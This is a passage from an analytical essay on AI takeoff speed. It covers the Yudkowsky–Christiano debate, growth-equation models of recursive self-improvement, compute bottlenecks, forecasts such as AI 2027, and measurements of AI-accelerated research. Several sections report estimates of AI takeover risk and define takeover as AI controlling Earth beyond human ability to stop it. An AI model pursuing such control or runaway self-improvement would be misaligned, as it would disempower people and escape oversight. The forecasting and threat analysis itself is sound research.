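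World output gives little early warning, because AI would be a small part of it until late in the transition. In a 2023 exchange with the researcher Steven Byrnes, Christiano suggested also watching the revenue of large general-purpose AI systems. On the slow view, this revenue would reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the fast view, it would reach only a lower level by then, which Christiano suggested could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion.

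If each factor of ten is equally likely, revenue has a two in three chance of reaching $1 billion, roughly Christiano's estimate for 2023, under the fast view. Under the slow view, it is nearly certain to reach that level. Reaching $1 billion should therefore multiply the odds of a slow takeoff by 3/2, and reaching $100 billion should multiply the original odds by 3. Someone who began with a one in three chance of a fast takeoff would lower it to 25% at $1 billion and 14% at $100 billion.

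Byrnes rejected the calculation. He did not regard current language models as early forms of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about their revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think that weaker systems will stop short of transforming the world, and so must expect their revenue to level off somewhere. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on where they expected revenue to level off. Revenue of $100 billion is only weak evidence against the view of someone who always thought that language models might become as valuable as the internet.

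### Choosing the reference class

The main weakness of forecasting from past cases is that each side can choose the cases that suit it. In September 2021 Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, airplanes, cars, solar panels, genome sequencing and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano realized that Yudkowsky would say the reverse, that history pointed to an abrupt takeoff and gradualists were extrapolating from something odd. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one.

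The choice of measure creates the same difficulty. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was five or six years ahead of the trend in computer Go, measured in stones, the unit of Go handicaps. Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked, in hindsight, a measure that made the result seem predictable, and he proposed Elo ratings, which depend on who beats whom. Christiano explained that he had converted his stones from Elo, but when he reworked the figures, he raised his estimate to about ten years.

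One remedy is to use several reference classes. Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI, for example, drew on classes as different as ambitious research goals and unsolved mathematical conjectures. Suppose that large jumps occur in 2% of cases in major industries, 15% in small research fields and 50% in a third class of unusual breakthroughs. A forecaster who weights these classes at 70%, 20% and 10% gets a 9.4% chance of a jump, and more than half of that comes from the class with the least weight. Using several classes prevents anyone from relying only on the most convenient one, but people can still argue about the weights. Christiano's own estimate of a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is far above any low base rate, so he clearly considers more than the historical record.

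Another remedy is to let the other side choose the question. Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI. If Christiano had been picking reference classes that favored his view, an opponent who chose the questions should have been able to expose this. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't find an event on which Christiano would have a strong opinion, because Christiano kept saying that the present was too unlike the conditions he was describing. Yudkowsky admitted that he had a similar problem.

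His complaint had some basis. Yudkowsky asked how surprising it would be if one company suddenly released really good machine translation. Christiano said he would first need to know how much Google spent on translation and earned from it, though he thought ten competent people might well outperform Google Translate. A forecaster who needs that much detail about every case can easily explain away a surprise afterward, unless he makes his forecast beforehand, which Christiano was willing to do.

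### Gradual progress and the risk of takeover

Christiano has long argued that AI could be catastrophic without an abrupt takeoff. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that the basic danger was that people might create competitors with different goals, and that this had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall but isn't safer in every way. In a slow takeoff, AI that was not yet superhuman would cause huge economic and social changes before the greatest dangers arrived.

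In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longtime believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that once AI fully automates AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

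Christiano sounded more alarmed two months later. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as people do today, and that people are powerless to stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the three-year risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. The 15% he gave in September also allowed for a possible slowdown, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

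A week after the first lecture, Christiano said in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft.

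Christiano added that there was very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing. This forecast also fits his crossover argument, in which steady gains in research ability lead to an explosion once AI can do the research alone. But it fits poorly with his output test, because world output is still growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and doubled output within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition, since no four-year doubling would have come first.

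## Quantitative takeoff models that combine mechanism and data

If AI took over AI research, progress might accelerate, hold steady or slow down, depending on numbers that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had in 2021. Economists and forecasters have since tried to estimate those numbers with semi-mechanistic models, which take their equations from a causal account and fit the parameters to data. Epidemiologists work similarly. They know that infected people infect others, and they use case counts to estimate how many.

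The causal mechanism in a model of AI takeoff is the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. Records of how much research effort it took to double software efficiency in the past give some idea of how strong the loop would be.

### The growth equation

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed standard. If developers can match an old model with half the computation, A has doubled. The computation needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A doubled about every nine months.

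Call research effort R. The equation is then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to parallel effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, they never become harder. If it is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

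As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. To keep A growing at a constant rate, employers have to keep adding researchers, as they have in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

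growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, even though the number of AI researchers keeps increasing. Modelers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. The three outcomes that Yudkowsky described in 2013 correspond roughly to r below 1 (fizzle), equal to 1 (combustion) and above 1 (explosion).

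The equation also shows how quickly progress accelerates. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 1, β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
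|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| No limit (β = 0) | 0.5 | 17 hours | 2 years |

The bottom row of the table is Christiano's most extreme scenario from 2021, in which doublings take a year, then six months, then three. Both that scenario and Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the computers they improve assume no diminishing returns. With r at 1.2, progress still accelerates, but the second doubling takes almost eleven months, and someone living through the first few years might not notice much change. If the first doubling is faster, all the times in the table shrink in proportion. For example, if it took three months, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take about 19 months.

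If r stays above 1, A eventually becomes infinite in the equation. Nobody expects that, since some tasks need a minimum amount of computation however good the software is. The modelers expect r to fall as software approaches such limits, so a value above 1 today implies only temporary acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition for the period before AI can do all the research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by *a*%, and a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by *b*%. Progress accelerates without added people or computers if *a* times *b*, the strength of the feedback loop, exceeds β. A low enough value of either *a* or *b* therefore prevents the acceleration. If r is below 1, even complete automation would not cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected.

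### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history because, when research effort grows steadily, A eventually grows r times as fast as effort does. If effort doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from such evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that if AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

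Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe these estimates as highly uncertain and based on limited data and simplified assumptions. The data also come from a period when people did the research. AI companies were buying computers while they hired researchers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. If computers contributed more than the estimates assume, r is lower than estimated.

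Substituting A for R also treats better software only as more copies of the same researcher. Better AI can also take over tasks that previously only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives these two effects separate parameters, one for how much more research a unit of computing power yields and another for how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The distinction matters because the model treats research tasks as complements, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. For example, a million AI programmers would achieve little if a few hundred people still had to choose every experiment.

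Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helped them suggested a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. In September 2026, they concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger, though they called the calculation back-of-the-envelope.

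### Whether computing power would limit the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power for experiments as well as for running themselves, which the discussion so far has left out. Researchers test ideas by training models, so if the number of AI researchers multiplies while computing power for experiments stays the same, most of them may have nothing useful to do.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labor and experiments start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies labor a hundredfold without adding computing power for experiments. If the two are almost perfect substitutes, research output rises about fiftyfold. If σ is 1, output rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5 it almost doubles, and at σ = 0 it doesn't rise.

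Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their baseline model implied that labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so software progress could keep accelerating on existing computers. Their alternative model also accounted for experiments getting bigger, and it put σ at about zero, which would rule this out. If a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, then a company that trains models ten times larger needs ten times as much computing power to run the same number of experiments.

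Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. But they add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve those extrapolations. Another reply, from an online summary of Eth and Davidson's paper *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same computers should be able to run more and more of them. This is a good answer unless researchers need the efficiency gains to test ever larger models, in which case the number of experiments may not rise much.

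Training time is another possible limit, since large training runs can take three months or more. In the table above, the tenth doubling at r = 2 takes 16 days, so that rate would be possible only if developers no longer had to train each system from scratch. They can already improve an existing model repeatedly with further training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. The supply of internet text also will not grow fast enough to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, and much of AI research can be checked in the same way. Biology is harder because the feedback comes from slow, expensive physical experiments.

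### From an equation to a forecast

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was one of the first formal models of an AI takeoff. It covered spending on computers, hardware research and software research. In the model, AI contributed more as it automated more tasks, so acceleration began well before full automation. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, by economic value, to being able to do all of it.

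Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places the feedback loop inside a model of the whole economy. AI automates work, which raises output, and investors put some of the extra output into more computers and AI research. Adjustment costs limit how quickly they can expand. Epoch AI published the model as an interactive tool that lets people try their own assumptions, so its results are best read more as scenarios than as a forecast.

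Davidson, by then at the research organization Forethought, returned to modeling software alone with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Besides r, their model depends on how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research and how far software still is from its limits. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more computers, although only software improves in the model. To model the explosion itself in more detail, they left out hardware research and partial automation, which the 2023 framework had included.

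Forecasters gave lower odds on a similar question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated an 18% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Both questions concern a threefold speed-up, but Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can do all AI research.

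The best-known forecast of this kind accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might progress from 2025 onwards, drawing on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was much more plausible than a much earlier arrival.

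In December 2025 several of them replaced the models behind the scenario with a single model of both timelines and takeoff (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, largely because the modelers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. They have revised the forecast several times since. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

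METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much the forecast depends on the details by using 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It omits a separate stage at which AI fully automates coding, as well as superhuman "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, and in most simulations research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The faster forecasts of the AI Futures Model reached superintelligence by about mid-2031. Removing the most contested mechanisms therefore delayed abrupt progress but did not prevent it, at least if growth in computing power and algorithmic progress continued at their current rates.

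### Measuring AI's effect on research

All these forecasts depend on how much AI already speeds up research, which is difficult to measure. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR has since collected newer data on how AI accelerates software developers (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026), but the trial remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions.

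Faster coding also doesn't necessarily make research much faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review caused the delay, as reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

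A discussion of a 2026 post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa about the speed-up at Anthropic includes a limiting case. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and a result needs both in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work, and output would only double.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, though OpenAI noted that it had also acquired much more computing power. Agents had needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which they succeeded, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what people asked them to do. OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of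 its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

Its November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows that agents' success still varied widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that OpenAI researchers' use of agents, valued at the prices the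 company charges its customers, had recently been doubling about once a month. These figures measure agents' work and success, though, and either can rise much more than the pace of research does.

METR tried to measure that pace directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

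The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR measured progress on what it called "well specified tasks" (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). AI might improve faster at such tasks than at open-ended work, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR attributed so much of the speedup to AI.

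There is also some doubt about whether the data show a faster trend or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

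### What a doubled pace would imply

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that. AI capabilities grow through better software and more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

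Software progress in turn depends on both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, software progress rises only with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises the requirement, perhaps to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra stresses that ten times as much labor means giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues.

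The calculation assumes an answer to the dispute over computing power. If σ were close to zero, no amount of extra labor could have tripled software progress on its own. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration and that Anthropic did not also greatly increase its computing power for experiments. The finding does not show that σ will stay high as labor grows another tenfold.

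The AI Futures modelers changed their forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Unless developers deliberately slowed down, all of the modelers now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. They gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

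To update the model, the modelers ran it with many combinations of parameters and kept only the runs that reached a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the median moved later. This is a reasonable way to combine a model with new data, but it works only if the model's structure is right. When an observation falls in the top 4% of a model's predictions, the surviving runs may match the observed speed for the wrong reasons. The modelers looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

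### Objections to the models

Small changes in uncertain parameters can reverse a model's prediction. Ten doublings take about six years at r = 1.2 and about twenty-five at r = 0.8, and existing data can hardly distinguish those values with confidence. Judgment also affects parameters that look technical. The AI Futures Model originally used the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when AI would automate coding, which required choosing how long a task an automated coder should be able to complete. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered this requirement from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

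In August, his group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses", since it was unclear what task length, if any, would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. In November they compared their main model with several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of these methods rely on the same METR assessment or on Anthropic's own figures.

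The choice of equations is a deeper problem, because more data on the parameters may not fix it. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about computing power by changing one assumption about experiments. All the models also treat research ability as rising smoothly, so none of them could produce the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects, in which one missing insight makes the others work. A modeler could add a threshold for such a jump, but would have no data to estimate where it lies. Yudkowsky's old complaint against Hanson also applies to r, since researchers estimated it from human research and now use it to predict research done by AI.

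The best defense of these models is that every takeoff forecast relies on assumptions about diminishing returns and bottlenecks, and an equation at least makes them explicit. A model that assigned a 4% probability to something that then apparently happened is also easier to correct than a theory that gave no probability.

Better data would settle some of the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, because most of the evidence exists only inside the companies that are automating their own research.

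## Why the same evidence persuades one side and not the other

Better data would narrow the estimates in these models but might not bring Yudkowsky and Christiano much closer to agreement. In 2021 they argued about AI results in Go and Atari games and drew opposite lessons, often from the same numbers.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In 2012 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. By 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, was far stronger. (Yudkowsky and Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of a later program that also played chess.) In a discussion with colleagues on 21 September 2021, Christiano tried to calculate how far ahead of trend these programs were.

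Christiano first measured progress in stones, the extra pieces a weaker Go player can start with on the board. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the old trend, and about one of those stones came from more computing power. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight stones. Christiano estimated that it was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, subtracted three for extra computing power, and called the result five or six years ahead of schedule.

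Yudkowsky found eight stones hard to believe. He would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine. But Christiano followed DeepMind in using "one stone" to mean a fixed gap of 230 Elo points, rather than a real handicap stone. At that gap, the stronger player should win about 79% of games.

Christiano then recalculated directly in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and a little more because ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top, which left seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on about ten.

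The switch from stones to Elo explains only part of the change. At 230 points to the stone, 3,200 points is about 14 stones, which is nine years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. The rest came from correcting his first estimate, which he acknowledged had understated how much AlphaGo improved before it faced Lee Sedol. He nearly doubled his estimate after one objection, even though he is a careful forecaster and Go has numerical ratings.

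It matters even more which event one measures, and against what.

| What one looks at | How abrupt it seems |
|---|---|
| Strength of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | About on trend |
| Date when a program first beat the best humans | Slightly early |
| Strength of AlphaGo Zero | About ten years ahead of trend |
| Forecasts before the match with Lee Sedol | A surprise, since skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance |

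Christiano judged by playing strength, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to how surprised people had been. AlphaGo shocked Yudkowsky more than AlphaGo Zero did because the later program had a precedent, though he thought it might be the larger achievement. He did not recall anyone in the field announcing a year in advance that programs were about to beat top professionals. He had not disagreed with the 20% forecast. Christiano answered that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo look normal. Yudkowsky said he would have been impressed if Christiano had predicted the result at the time.

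Both men also pointed out that AlphaGo contained few new ideas. Yudkowsky concluded that a small technical step can cause a large jump in ability. Christiano thought it showed that the jump had not come from a brilliant insight, since DeepMind had added neural networks to existing Go programs in almost the most obvious way. Individual programmers had written the earlier programs, and he expected a jump of a few years' progress when a large, well-funded laboratory took over from them.

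A result favors one theory over another only if the other made it less likely. Suppose Yudkowsky's view implied a 40% chance of such a jump in Go, and Christiano's implied 30% because so few people worked on the game. The jump would multiply the odds in Yudkowsky's favor by only 1.3. If Christiano's view had implied a 4% chance, the jump would multiply them by ten. These invented figures show how the two men could agree about what happened in Go but disagree about what it proved, because they disagreed about what Christiano's view would have predicted in 2015.

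### EfficientZero

EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, was new when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it in November 2021. Yudkowsky claimed that it falsified Christiano's view, but he withdrew the claim within days because he had a better idea of how large the improvement was.

EfficientZero's developers reported scores 170% to 180% better than the previous best. Shah at first read this as 1.7 to 1.8 times the old score, then realized it meant 2.7 to 2.8 times. Yudkowsky thought ratios of scores meant little, and asked how much more play the older program would have needed to catch up. DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames of play, and EfficientZero used 100,000, so the gain could in principle have been as large as 2,000-fold, but the outside estimate was about fourfold.

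Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had not stopped there. Yudkowsky replied on 5 November that he had at first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He said a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary software progress and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. On 26 November he conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", a little credit for the better prediction. He blamed part of his mistake on rushing to share exciting news, which often turns out to be less exciting than it first looks. Christiano agreed that the point was small and that the exact size of the gain was still unsettled.

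Christiano also explained why the old record had been easy to beat. EfficientZero combined MuZero's method of planning ahead with a better method of predicting the game that a small academic group had already published. He thought joining the two would have been enough to beat the record. DeepMind researchers tested a similar combination in other environments at about the same time, and it doubled MuZero's efficiency.

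Even a tenfold gain might not have resolved much of the disagreement, because Christiano allowed for large jumps in neglected fields and Yudkowsky thought the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected.

### An innovation or an industry

Yudkowsky suggested that a basic question was whether AGI would be more like an innovation or more like the performance of a large industry, and Christiano agreed. An innovation can start working on a particular day, while an industry's performance usually rises smoothly because it is the sum of thousands of small improvements.

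Christiano and Yudkowsky could each fit the Wright brothers' aircraft into their view, and they later compared the two interpretations in a discussion with Cotra. Yudkowsky likens the first flight at Kitty Hawk to the first AGI, and all earlier AI to the history of travel before aircraft. In his view, nobody could have predicted the flight by studying earlier industries.

As Cotra explained Christiano's view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight at Kitty Hawk, possibly with AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. In this view, AI is now in the equivalent of the decades when engineers developed fragile early planes into airliners. The first flight was a jump in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, but not in the cost of traveling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce. The history of aviation can't show which of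 these interpretations is right, because they differ over which part of that history corresponds to the present.

Bensinger asked why the record of other technologies should matter. An algorithm that can reason like a human scientist without enormous computing power either exists or doesn't, and he saw no reason to expect more sudden jumps in the length of bridges or the size of ships in a universe where it does.

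Shulman answered that the record shows how useful ideas are distributed. With thousands or millions of people contributing, he said, progress has rarely depended on one enormous idea, including in computer science. This did not persuade Yudkowsky, who imagined someone at the dawn of humanity using the heights at which animals fly to calculate how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere.

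Shulman's answer is a good reason to start from the record of past technologies, since people will search for AGI much as they searched for other inventions. But Bensinger is also right that knowledge of a particular technology can outweigh the average for all technologies. The more one knows about the technology, the more that knowledge should count. Yudkowsky believes he understands something important about how minds work, so he infers almost nothing about AGI from bridges. Someone who doubts that anyone understands minds that well has more reason to rely on the record.

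Christiano did change his assessment when a case contradicted a number he had already given. On 24 September he said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked about the Transformer. Christiano looked up the original paper and read its results as a gain of about a hundredfold in English-to-German translation and about tenfold in English-to-French. He said this surprised him and counted as evidence against his view, though he wanted to check the figures further. He also counted AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as evidence against his view.

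He kept the view because it concerns how much of all progress comes from such leaps, and he expected the leaps to shrink as fields grew. But he said that if teams of ten or twenty people were still making hundredfold gains when AI was close to transforming the world, events would be very far from what he expected.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

Each side accused the other of relying on a miracle. Yudkowsky opened his exchange with Christiano by complaining that "Takeoff Speeds" asked for "a specific miracle" while presenting it as the default. In his view, AI would have to become general enough to double the world economy over four years, yet nobody could build anything much more general during that time.

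Shulman already expected AI to speed up AI research, leading to wildly accelerating progress. He said a huge algorithmic leap just as this feedback began would be a "separate, additional miracle", and that a forecast that needed one should get a lower probability.

Shulman is right if the leap and the feedback are independent. If such leaps happen in one year out of twenty, the chance of one in a particular year is only 5%. But Yudkowsky thinks the leap could start the feedback, so his forecast doesn't depend on a coincidence in timing, though it still depends on a kind of leap that Shulman considers very rare.

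Yudkowsky sometimes presented his view as the more modest one, since he thought Christiano expected the world to be too orderly. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky gave "less than a month" a lot of probability just because he was considering a very broad range of takeoff times, many of them shorter than a month. Yudkowsky answered, "Not exactly."

Treating ignorance as the default has its own difficulty, because very different forecasts could pass for honest statements of ignorance. Suppose all anyone knows is that a foom will take between two hours and two years. If it is equally likely to end in any hour of that range, the chance that it takes less than a month is about 4%. If every tenfold increase in length is equally likely instead, so that 2 to 20 hours is as probable as 200 to 2,000, the chance is about 65%. Cotra similarly told Yudkowsky that his view was narrower than he made it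 sound, because he was more confident than Christiano that powerful AGI would come soon.

So neither assuming smooth progress nor assuming ignorance is a neutral starting point. Putting the burden of proof on one side means choosing starting probabilities, and people should defend those directly.

### Trend lines drawn afterward

Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything", because after any event someone can find a curve that leads to it. He imagined that if AI ended the world as he expected, any survivors might fit a curve to data that included the final three years and conclude that everything had gone according to trend.

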